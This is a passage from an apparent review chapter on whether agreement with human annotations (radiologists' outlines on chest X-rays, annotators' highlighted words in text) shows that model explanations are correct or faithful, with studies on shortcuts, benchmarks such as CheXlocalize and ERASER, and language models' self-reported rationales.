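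Sucholutsky and Griffiths state that similarity to people helps a model learn to the extent that people represent the world accurately. They illustrate the value of shared representations with a sixteenth-century alchemist who learns little from watching a modern chemist at work, because the two have such different ideas of what the materials are. In their example, the alchemist would gain by thinking more like the chemist. People are in the chemist's position when they judge everyday photographs, and training a model on their judgements improves it. If the model understood the subject better than people do, the same training would make it easier for people to follow but worse at its task.

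## Outlines drawn by radiologists on chest X-rays

Outlining disease on a chest X-ray, unlike drawing a box around a dog, requires training, and two trained readers often outline it differently. Doctors also act on the heat maps, which several large makers of X-ray software use to show where the model supposedly found a problem. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the maps could help doctors see whether a model uses the same areas they do or irrelevant parts of the image.

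### The CheXlocalize benchmark

In a 2022 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested that idea and produced a public benchmark called CheXlocalize. They trained classifiers on CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested seven explainers on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined every finding in 668 test X-rays, and their outlines became the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings independently. Their agreement with the reference set a human benchmark, so the heat maps only had to match the reference as well as other experts did. The three also marked the single most representative point of each finding, and their hit rate was compared with that of the heat map's highest point.

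Saporta and colleagues scored only true positives, where both the reference and the method under test had marked the finding. They didn't want to count the classifier's mistakes against its heat maps, since the classifier had to detect the findings while the benchmark radiologists already knew which were present. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out false alarms, where a doctor most needs a warning. False alarms have no reference outline because there is no disease to draw around.

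The best combination was GradCAM with the convolutional network DenseNet-121. Its overlap with the reference (IoU) was on average 24.0 percent lower than the human benchmark, and its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower. It did worst on lung lesions, with 76.2 percent less overlap than the radiologists. Heat maps generally did poorly on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The radiologists were also far from perfect agreement. Their highest average IoU was 0.72, on enlarged hearts.

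Some of the agreement arises because findings usually appear in the same places. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with a stricter version of the centre-dot baseline, which draws a box around the main region of each heat map and then moves it without changing its size. On CheXlocalize, GradCAM's boxes beat the best of these displaced boxes on two of eight findings under one overlap measure and three of ten under another. The benchmark radiologists beat the best displaced versions of their own annotations on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested, so it is possible to beat this baseline. On a second collection, a box fixed in one place found every enlarged heart under a lenient criterion.

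Researchers still use CheXlocalize to compare models and explanation methods, as in *MedicalPatchNet* (2026). Small score differences deserve caution because *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) found that overlap varied substantially between training runs that differed only in random starting weights.

### Support devices and consolidation

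Two results that don't show in the averages are hard to interpret. The first concerns support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and breathing tubes. The classifier detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, meaning that an X-ray with a device almost always scored higher than one without. But the heat maps had an IoU of only 0.163, and their highest point fell on a device 35.5 percent of the time, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 90 percent.

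The explainer, GradCAM, may be causing the mismatch with the radiologists' outlines. Its map was a 14-by-14 grid stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell covered a square about 140 pixels wide, much wider than a catheter. Even a map that marks the right cells will mostly cover the tissue around the catheter.

The classifier may also have used evidence outside the outlines. Saporta and colleagues told the radiologists to ignore heart-monitor wires and stickers on the skin. If patients with tubes usually have monitor wires too, a classifier could detect the tubes accurately from the wires, and a faithful heat map would fall outside the outline. Nobody has shown that this happened. Digitally removing the wires and measuring the change in the classifier's score would test it. The low overlap is good reason for doctors not to use this heat map to find a tube, but it is weak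 evidence about whether the classifier is reliable.

The second result concerns consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. The heat maps' IoU was 128.1 percent *higher* than the human benchmark. Taken at face value, this means GradCAM located consolidation more than twice as well as three radiologists did.

A more ordinary explanation is the size of the outlines. Qiu found that the benchmark radiologists drew smaller areas than the reference radiologists, with a median of 68 percent of the reference area across all findings. An outline of that size can't have an IoU above 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the reference. Heat maps tended to be large, which helps when the reference is large too. Qiu doesn't report the sizes for consolidation separately, so this explanation is likely but unproven. The heat maps also didn't significantly beat the radiologists'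 hit rate on any finding, which counts against the idea that they located disease better. The consolidation result is better evidence that experts agree only loosely on where consolidation begins and ends.

Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models or the explainers caused the poor localization. They describe a "nightmare scenario" in which doctors reject a sound model because a faulty explainer made it look wrong, and they advise against using heat maps to judge which parts of an image a model relies on. Despite this advice, *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment* (2026) reports strong agreement between GradCAM maps and radiologists, and presents its analyses as proof that the predictions rest on meaningful anatomy.

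Qiu's own explainer, PACE, overlaps more with radiologists' boxes than GradCAM does but is less faithful to the classifier. PACE multiplies the classifier's heat map by a second map of how unusual each patch looks compared with the same place on other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network, so it contains no information about the classifier. With the usual way of drawing boxes, 63.6 percent of PACE's boxes reached an IoU of at least 0.1 with the radiologists' boxes, compared with 56.9 percent for GradCAM. Qiu then covered small parts of each X-ray, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and compared these changes with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.15 for PACE and 0.20 for GradCAM. Ranking the two explainers by overlap would therefore select the wrong one for explaining the classifier, which is the explainer-selection effect from the invented example of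 models A and B. Qiu recommends PACE only for finding disease.

### Hospital markings and chest drains

A model that relies on a shortcut, such as recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from, would score poorly against radiologists' outlines. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861. A network could also identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time.

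The pneumonia model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. To test whether the two institutions' different pneumonia rates caused this gap, Zech and colleagues built training sets that varied only in how the cases were divided between them. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two institutions. When the rates differed about tenfold, its scores rose on images from the two institutions but not on those from Indiana.

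Part of the signal that identified the hospital came from laterality labels, the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, but many other regions also contributed. A heat map centred on one of these letters would get a low overlap score and give good reason to distrust a pneumonia model.

Treatment devices create a similar problem. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found drains in most of the pneumothorax X-rays in a widely used NIH collection, so those patients had already been treated. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites an AUROC on that collection of 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. A model that relies on drains does worse on untreated patients,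 who most need the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found signs of the same problem in a model trained on both medical images and text. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the model was more confident that they had one if a drain was present.

A chest drain sometimes sits right beside the trapped air, so if a model relies on the drain as a shortcut, its heat map could still overlap the radiologist's outline. Restricting a model to the expected region doesn't remove shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* cropped X-rays to the lungs before training networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, but the networks still learned to use differences between the sources of the images.

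### Signals that doctors do not see

A model would also score poorly against radiologists' outlines if it used information that doctors don't know is in the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. On three collections of chest X-rays, the networks had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, and of 0.91 to 0.98 when trained on one collection and tested on another.

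They then tried to find the cue:

- **Body size:** body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, barely above guessing.
- **Disease:** the diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. Adding age, sex and body size raised this only to 0.65.
- **Bone density:** after the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels, where bone appears, the networks still scored about 0.95.
- **Location:** in the team's earlier preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, removing any one of nine squares left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on a single square scored between 0.60 and 0.88.
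- **Visible anatomy:** performance stayed high after a filter removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray.

Heat maps did not explain how the model made its predictions. No region consistently mattered, and covering the areas the maps highlighted lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. An overlap score would have been meaningless because no radiologist would know what to outline.

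Models can still predict race from X-rays taken at other hospitals, but the signal they use may not come from the body. In one supplementary test, a network trained on data with equal disease rates scored only 0.75. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way staff take and process X-rays affects the predictions, and that correcting for this reduced bias in diagnosis. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound across institutions, but their race predictions didn't transfer well and seemed to depend on other differences between patient groups. However, models that Gichoya and colleagues trained on data from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still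 predicted race, so simple differences between machines can't be the whole explanation.

Predicting sex from photographs of the retina is a clearer case of a bodily signal that experts had missed. Poplin and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.97 in 2018. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) says this result captivated ophthalmologists but had not yet been replicated. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) came close, with 0.93. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the Korot model's accuracy was 86.5 percent on data like its training data and 78.6 percent on an outside dataset. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported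 an AUROC of 0.80 on a more varied group of patients.

Researchers have since described part of this signal using features that ophthalmologists can measure, such as the angles of blood vessels. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* identified the sex of young adults from such features with an AUROC of 0.78. In women, the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was more oval, and one of the arteries ran closer to the centre of vision. An expert asked in 2017 to outline the evidence for a patient's sex would probably have marked none of this, and a benchmark built on such outlines would have penalised a model for using it.

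### Telling a shortcut from a real signal

A low score for agreement with radiologists' outlines can't show whether a pneumonia model uses the lettering in the corner of the X-ray or a faint sign of disease that radiologists overlook, because the score only compares locations on an unaltered image. Telling the two apart requires changing the lettering, leaving the signs of disease as they are, and checking whether the model's output changes.

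Testing a model at another hospital can often reveal that it relies on a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that COVID-19 models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that predict race lost very little in the same kind of test. But some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Hospitals everywhere treat a pneumothorax with a drain, and many may share the habits in taking X-rays that help reveal race. Good results elsewhere therefore show that a cue is widespread, but not that it is medically sound.

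Researchers can test a suspected cue by balancing how often it appears across groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. The gap was significant in the original data but no longer detectable when drains were equally common across the groups. Other researchers change the image itself, as *RoentMod* (2025) does with synthetic edits to X-rays. If adding a drain to a healthy patient's X-ray raises the pneumothorax score, the model is using the drain, regardless of what the heat map highlights.

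Confirming an unfamiliar signal takes independent evidence of the disease. *Development and multicenter external validation of a deep learning model* (2026) describes a model that detects a spinal ligament turning to bone. In one case, the heat map marked a lesion that was only subtly visible on the X-ray, and a CT scan confirmed it. This is a single case, but the method is sound because a CT scan can confirm a finding that a radiologist might have missed when outlining the X-ray.

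### Plausible heat maps and correct diagnoses

Saporta and colleagues found that heat maps overlapped the reference outlines more when the classifier was more confident, and suggested that the maps might be safer to use then. But the classifier already reports its confidence, so a heat map is useful as a warning only if it adds information beyond that. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether it does, using two models trained at NIH and more than 300,000 decisions per model on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

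Their measure of plausibility was how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest, compared with an even spread over the image. They then asked how well it separated correct positive findings from false alarms, which made up about half to two-thirds of the positives. These are the AUROCs for DenseNet-121, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Test images | Heat map concentrated on the chest | Model's confidence |
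|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The model's confidence modestly predicted whether a finding was correct at every hospital, but the heat map was useful only in Hanoi. At NIH, among equally confident findings, those with more plausible heat maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. An error detector that learned this pattern at NIH did worse in Hanoi with the heat map than without it. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from differences in which diseases the model reported at each hospital. Even after they refitted the detector on local data, the heat map didn't make it better at catching false alarms.

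These maps had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, so they did depend on what the models had learned. They failed as warnings because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease. Checking that a map falls on the chest is a much looser test than checking that it matches an outline, and a stricter measure might have done better. However, Chapagai and colleagues cite Zain and colleagues, who compared heat maps with radiologists' boxes on the Hanoi data and also concluded that overlap is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

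*Secure Diagnostics* (2025), by contrast, reports that bone fracture detection models that were more robust to deliberate attacks had heat maps closer to experts' outlines. This fits the argument that a model can be more reliable when it uses the evidence a human would, but robustness to attacks is not the same as accuracy at a new hospital.

### How clinicians use heat maps

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) says that heat maps are usually shown so users can decide whether the AI relied on an appropriate area or on one they consider incorrect or inconsequential. Judging the AI this way could catch a model that uses lettering in the corner of the X-ray. But users would also reject sound evidence that looks unfamiliar and accept false alarms whose evidence lies in the right place.

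Studies of clinicians give mixed results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with heat maps, and they read about 25 percent faster. But they had already read the same scans without the maps, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. The maps also matched the radiologists' outlines well, with an IoU of 0.72, so the study does not show how the radiologists would have responded to a convincing map of a wrong answer.

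Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study that gave clinicians a systematically biased model, and explanations did not offset the harm the model caused. But clinicians don't trust every heat map. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heat maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease, and none agreed that the maps were specific. Some found them too broad and others found them incomplete.

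Gichoya and colleagues argue that if a model used race to misdiagnose some patients, a radiologist could not detect this from the X-ray, even with a heat map. Measuring errors separately for each racial group can detect it. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models on data from a Boston hospital. AUROC did not differ significantly by race for any of the models, but the false alarm rate did for 107 of them. The audit needed only the models' answers, the correct diagnoses and the patients' recorded race, so nobody had to recognise the evidence the models used.

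## Words highlighted by annotators in text

A rationale is the set of words that a person or an explainer marks as the reason for a text's label, much as a radiologist outlines part of an image. People need no special training to mark one in a film review. Rationales are also easier to test than outlines, because a researcher can delete the marked words and run the model again. The same explanation can therefore get two scores, one for how well it agrees with people's rationales and one for how much deleting its words changes the model's output.

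### The ERASER benchmark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathers seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for a label, and proposes common measures for all of them. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, checking a claim against Wikipedia, and deciding whether a clinical trial found an effect.

Annotators were told to mark whole sentences in some datasets and words in others. In e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, annotators who chose "neither" could mark words only in the second sentence. If a model used the first sentence, an explainer that correctly reported this would lose points because of this rule.

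Annotators of the same dataset agreed fairly well on which words to highlight. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured it.

ERASER scores agreement with people by IoU, token F1 and AUPRC. For faithfulness it uses two measures that need no human reference:

$$
\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)
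$$

Here *m(x)* is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label given the whole text *x*, and *r* is the rationale. Comprehensiveness is how much that probability drops when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is how much it drops when the model gets only the rationale, and a *low* score is good because it means the rationale was enough to support the prediction.

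In an invented example, an annotator reads the review "The plot drags and the acting is dull, even on DVD" and marks "drags" and "dull". The model has learned that reviews mentioning DVDs are usually negative. It starts with a probability of 0.50 that the review is negative, adds 0.35 for "DVD", 0.03 for "drags" and 0.02 for "dull", and ignores the other words, which gives 0.90. One explainer marks the same two words as the annotator. Another marks "DVD" and "drags", the two words that contributed most to the model's prediction.

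Deleting "drags" and "dull" leaves a probability of 0.85, so the first explainer's comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Those two words alone give 0.55, so its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The same sums for the second explainer complete the table:

| Words marked | Token F1 (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drags", "dull" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
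| "DVD", "drags" | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

The first explainer matches the annotator's highlights perfectly but misdescribes the model. The deletion scores show this, but they don't show whether "DVD" is a good cue. Weak films may go straight to DVD more often, or the pattern may be a coincidence in this set of reviews. Testing the model on reviews from another source would help decide which.

The same reversal appeared in ERASER's own results. DeYoung and colleagues compared three explainers. One used attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words, and another used gradients. The third, LIME, alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six.

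On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, attention matched the annotators' highlights better than LIME did (AUPRC 0.244 against 0.208). But deleting the words that attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by only 0.036 on average, hardly more than deleting random words (0.029), while deleting LIME's top words lowered it by 0.213. On a set of common-sense questions, a random ordering of the words agreed with people better than LIME did (0.594 against 0.544), although LIME's comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence after deletion, was three times as high. In both cases, a researcher who chose the method that agreed better with people would have chosen the wrong one. LIME has an advantage in the deletion tests, however, because it builds its explanations in much the same way, by altering the text and observing the output.

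### How human highlights fare in the same tests

If people's highlights are the gold standard, they should score well on deletion tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) checked this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets, four of them from ERASER. They reversed the sufficiency scale so that 1 is the best score.

The highlights often scored poorly, and their scores depended on the model. RoBERTa, a neural language model, was the most accurate of the four types of model on nearly every dataset. Yet on five of the six datasets, the same human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler methods, logistic regression or a random forest. This is likely because RoBERTa used more of the surrounding text, so removing that text hurt its predictions more.

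Some failures were caused by the annotators. One annotator left out the album's title when marking the evidence that *No Way Out* appeared in 1997, and the marked words scored 0.005 for sufficiency. Another marked only one of the two insults in a comment, so deleting it barely changed the prediction. Other failures came from the model. The words "sits" and "laying" should be enough to show that two descriptions of a man on a couch contradict each other, but the model hadn't learned this, and the two words scored 0.002.

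High scores can also mislead. An annotator looking for personal attacks marked nothing in a harmless comment, and this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency because the model predicts "no attack" even when it is given no text. Carton and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting both scores for the model's prediction on an empty input.

They also found good evidence in favour of human highlights. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa gave more correct answers from the highlighted words alone than from the full text, in some cases after training on highlights. People had evidently picked out useful evidence and removed distractions. The highlighted words alone didn't improve accuracy for personal attacks or short snippets of film reviews. The gains on the other datasets show that highlights contain information about the label, but a model trained on full texts may still reach the label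 another way.

### Annotators' expectations and models' actual word use

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, used a dataset in which each annotator wrote a sentence meant to fool a model into misjudging whether the sentence followed from a given passage. When the model was fooled, the annotator explained why the correct label was correct and why the model might have made the mistake.

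For 60 of these examples, three of the researchers marked the words that the annotator seemed to consider important. They correlated these marks with each model's word importance according to integrated gradients. To remove chance patterns, they subtracted the correlation they got by pairing each example with an explanation written for a different example.

| Model family | Smaller version | Larger version |
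|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The larger version was more accurate in all three model families and agreed less with people's expectations. A crude model that ignores word order scored poorly on both accuracy and agreement. Without it, the two had essentially no correlation (−0.04). Agreement also did not predict results on HANS, a test that catches models relying on simple word-matching rules, although a model with human-like word importance might be expected to avoid such rules.

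These figures cover only examples that the models got wrong, so agreement might differ on correct answers. They also depend on integrated gradients with the signs ignored. In tests on photographs, Adebayo and colleagues found that this version's attributions changed little as they randomized the network's weights.

However, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) compared 16 models in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* and, contrary to their expectations, also found that larger models agreed less with human rationales. As with Fel and colleagues' image classifiers, we can't tell from the agreement score whether the better models had found better evidence or more shortcuts.

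### What a highlight records

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that a person who gives the right label may be unable to give a valid reason for it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. People's reports of their own thinking are also often inaccurate. Tan cites research on admission decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. Annotators will also give explanations for wrong labels, so an annotator's choice of rationale is no evidence that it is valid.

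Even a sound highlight leaves out most of the reasoning, because it marks the evidence but not how the evidence leads to the label. Which words annotators highlight also depends on their instructions. One team asked annotators for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, while another asked for *all* the words that reflect the sentiment. A review that praises the acting at length and ends with "skip it" could get quite different highlights under the two instructions, and an explainer's score would change with them.

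Tan separates tasks in which models imitate human judgement from those in which the label is a real-world outcome, such as whether a message became popular or a treatment worked. In the second kind, a model may find patterns that people don't recognise. Annotators can still highlight the words they think made a message popular, but these highlights are guesses. A benchmark that treated them as correct would penalise a model for using real patterns that the annotators missed.

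### Whose highlights count

Annotators also differ systematically from each other. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues collected rationales for sentiment and common-sense questions from six demographic groups, balanced by age and ethnicity, and found that the groups consistently disagreed. The 16 models they tested agreed best with older and white annotators. Neither larger models nor distillation, which trains a small model to copy a large one, made agreement more equal between the groups. A benchmark whose annotators come mostly from one group could therefore rank explainers or models differently from one with a broader mix.

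Annotators disagree even more on hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales* uses two collections of social media posts, one in English and one in Portuguese. Agreement on which words to mark, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect), was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese ones. The Portuguese collection had expert annotators and only two possible labels, which may explain part of the difference.

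Benchmarks usually settle such disagreements by keeping only the words that most annotators marked. In one English post attacking refugees and liberals, two annotators chose the label "hate speech" and marked words about immigration, Islam and politics. The third chose "offensive" and also marked "idiot". A majority vote drops "idiot", although that word plausibly best explains the third annotator's label. If a model also answered "offensive" and an explainer highlighted "idiot", the explainer would lose points.

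*Disagreeing Rationales* proposes weighting each word by how many annotators marked it. This keeps the variation between annotators and records human opinion more fairly. Models trained on these weights often classified text better and agreed more with people, though which version did best depended on the model and the measure.

### Training models on human highlights

Explanation regularisation trains a model to produce human-like highlights as well as correct labels. Like Fel and colleagues' training for image models, it adds an explanation penalty to the usual penalty for wrong labels. The explanation penalty grows with the difference between the human highlight and the output of one chosen explainer. Earlier researchers reported that models trained this way did better on unfamiliar data, and credited the improvement to the models relying more on the words people mark. They had mostly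 checked that reliance with the same explainer they used in training.

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews, using highlights derived from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases. They repeated each set-up 15 times from different random starts, then measured how well the output of several explainers that had not been used in training matched the highlights.

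The table's middle column shows ordinary explanation regularisation through attention in the model's top layer. For the last column, Ferreira and colleagues required the explanation penalty to be close to its lowest achievable value and measured it with attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers. The figures are AUROCs, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Explainer used for the check | No training on highlights | Trained through top-layer attention | Forced to match through attention rollout |
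|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 0.356 | 0.786 | 0.632 |
| Attention rollout | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.891 |
| Input × gradient | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.676 |
| ALTI | 0.590 | 0.645 | 0.879 |
| DecompX | 0.575 | 0.578 | 0.813 |

Ordinary training more than doubled the score of the explainer it targeted. The other explainers' scores hardly changed, except for a small rise for ALTI, which traces how information from different words mixes inside the model. Ferreira and colleagues examined attention layer by layer and found that only the top layer had come to resemble the human highlights. The model had met the target there, while the lower layers still used other words. A developer who looked only at top-layer attention would have concluded that the model now reasoned like a person.

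The forced version changed the scores of all five explainers, which is good evidence that these models relied more on the human-marked words. But they were worse classifiers. On full-length film reviews from another collection, average classification F1 was 91.0 without highlights, 93.1 with ordinary training and 89.6 with the forced version. On the original test set, the forced version lost about three points, while ordinary training made almost no difference. Ordinary training therefore improved performance on unfamiliar reviews without clearly changing which words the models used.

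The drop doesn't prove that the human-marked words are poor evidence, since a strict second objective can also make training harder. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one pre-trained model and one task, sentiment. But they found that agreement with human highlights did not predict which models would do well on unfamiliar reviews. Ying and colleagues had found the same for questions about images.

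Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, trained two language models to attend to randomly chosen words instead of the human-marked ones. On sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, this often improved on ordinary training by about as much as the human highlights did. The gains were largest with only 100 or 200 training examples, which suggested that the extra objective works as noise and keeps a model from memorising its data. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels so that a model could learn them only by memorising. The ordinary models soon began to memorise, but those trained with either human or random highlights did not.

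Human highlights did have an advantage over random words when the data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews, so that sentences in positive reviews ended in exclamation marks and those in negative reviews in question marks. In the hardest version, they altered 75 percent of the reviews, and a BERT model trained on that version scored an F1 of only 0.55 on normal reviews. With one form of attention training, human highlights raised this to 0.83 and random words to 0.57. The random words never included the planted punctuation, so steering the model away from the shortcut was not enough, and it apparently also had to be steered towards useful words.

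The model still relied on the shortcut, however. When the researchers reversed the punctuation, so that negative reviews had exclamation marks, its F1 was 0.01. The second model, DeBERTa, improved more on reversed reviews. One form of training raised its F1 on them from 0.05 to 0.37 with human highlights and to 0.20 with random words. Another form raised it to 0.45 with human highlights and 0.31 with random words, but made the model worse on normal reviews.

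This is a real benefit of human-likeness, though it came from a test in which the researchers knew that the unexpected cue was worthless.

Explainers may miss small changes that such training makes to a model. SHAP, a popular explainer that estimates each word's contribution to the prediction, showed no clear change even in the models that had become less sensitive to the planted punctuation. Ferreira and colleagues' unchanged scores could also reflect a missed change, though their explainers did detect the larger change in the forced models.

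### How prior beliefs affect readers

Researchers sometimes ask people to use the highlights, for instance to predict a model's answer, instead of comparing the highlights with a fixed reference. Readers' expectations can distort this test too. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of whether it is logical. For example, people reject the valid argument "if all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly" more often than the same argument about cats.

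In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021), 123 people predicted how a model would answer questions about short Wikipedia passages, whether or not the answer was right. One model answered reasonably well. The other always picked the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Participants saw the model's actual answer after each question, so they could learn from experience. Some saw highlights on the ten words that an explainer ranked highest, and others saw no highlights.

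| | No highlights | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the ordinary model's answer | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Predicted the odd model's answer | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Without highlights, people facing the odd model gave the *correct* answer 48 percent of the time and the model's answer only 16 percent of the time. They never learned its rule, despite the feedback. Highlights helped a great deal with both models, but integrated gradients was the better explainer for the ordinary model and the worse one for the odd model. A study that used only the ordinary model, as most had done, would have recommended it.

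In a second experiment, 48 people compared the highlights of two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When one of the two was the odd model, they chose correctly 89 percent of the time with the plain gradient and 95 percent with integrated gradients. González and colleagues then replaced the odd model with a weaker but sensible one, about 20 F1 points below the better model. Accuracy with the plain gradient was 85 percent, but with integrated gradients it fell to 52 percent, no better than chance. In about half the comments on the integrated-gradients highlights, participants complained that the words looked irrelevant.

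González and colleagues leave open whether those words were the more faithful ones. If they were, these readers rejected accurate information because it looked wrong, though an engineer might have made better use of it. The first experiment is more encouraging for people who must oversee an unfamiliar model. With highlights and some practice, non-experts could usually predict a model that reasoned nothing like them. But the model's rule was very simple, and the highlights may sometimes have revealed the answer by marking it.

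### Highlights that language models supply themselves

Researchers can also ask a language model to list the important words in its input. Because the answer is a list of words rather than a free-text account of the model's reasoning, they can score it in the same two ways as any other rationale. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared such lists with those from attention and gradient explainers.

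GPT-4 Turbo's lists agreed best with people. When it had to name as many words as the annotators had marked, its token F1 was 0.53 on e-SNLI, where random words scored 0.27. To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the listed words and counted how often the model changed its answer. They could do this only for three smaller open models, and at first the test barely worked. Llama-2 gave nearly every e-SNLI example the same label, and masking the *entire* text never changed its answer. After further training on the task, the models used the text and the results made more sense:

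| Words masked (e-SNLI) | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Words the model named | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Words from the best gradient explainer | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| Words people had marked | 50% | 50% | 51% |

For two of the three models, masking the words the model listed as important changed its answer less often than masking random words. Part of the reason may be that the models' lists were sometimes too short or included words that weren't in the text, which left fewer words to mask. But the gradient explainers did better than the models' own lists on all three of the study's datasets, including those for claim checking and medical biographies.

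Training Llama-3 on e-SNLI made it more accurate and raised the agreement between its gradient highlights and people's from 0.45 to 0.49, but lowered the agreement between the words it named and people's highlights from 0.43 to 0.30. The model was apparently learning to use more of the words people use, without getting better at reporting them. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones may describe themselves better.

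Although the annotators knew nothing about the models, the words they marked changed the answer in this test at least as often as any explainer's words in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On everyday language tasks, then, people's highlights can be a good guess at which words a trained model uses. This is compatible with *ICE*, which found almost no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on the same dataset, because human-marked words can matter to a model on average even if an explanation's overlap with them does not show how accurate that explanation is.

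## Answers planted in synthetic graph data

The annotators who highlighted film reviews had to judge which words justified a label. Researchers who generate their own data can choose the rule that assigns the labels, so they know exactly which part of each example determines its label. Graph researchers often do this, and the resulting reference looks more objective than a radiologist's outline.

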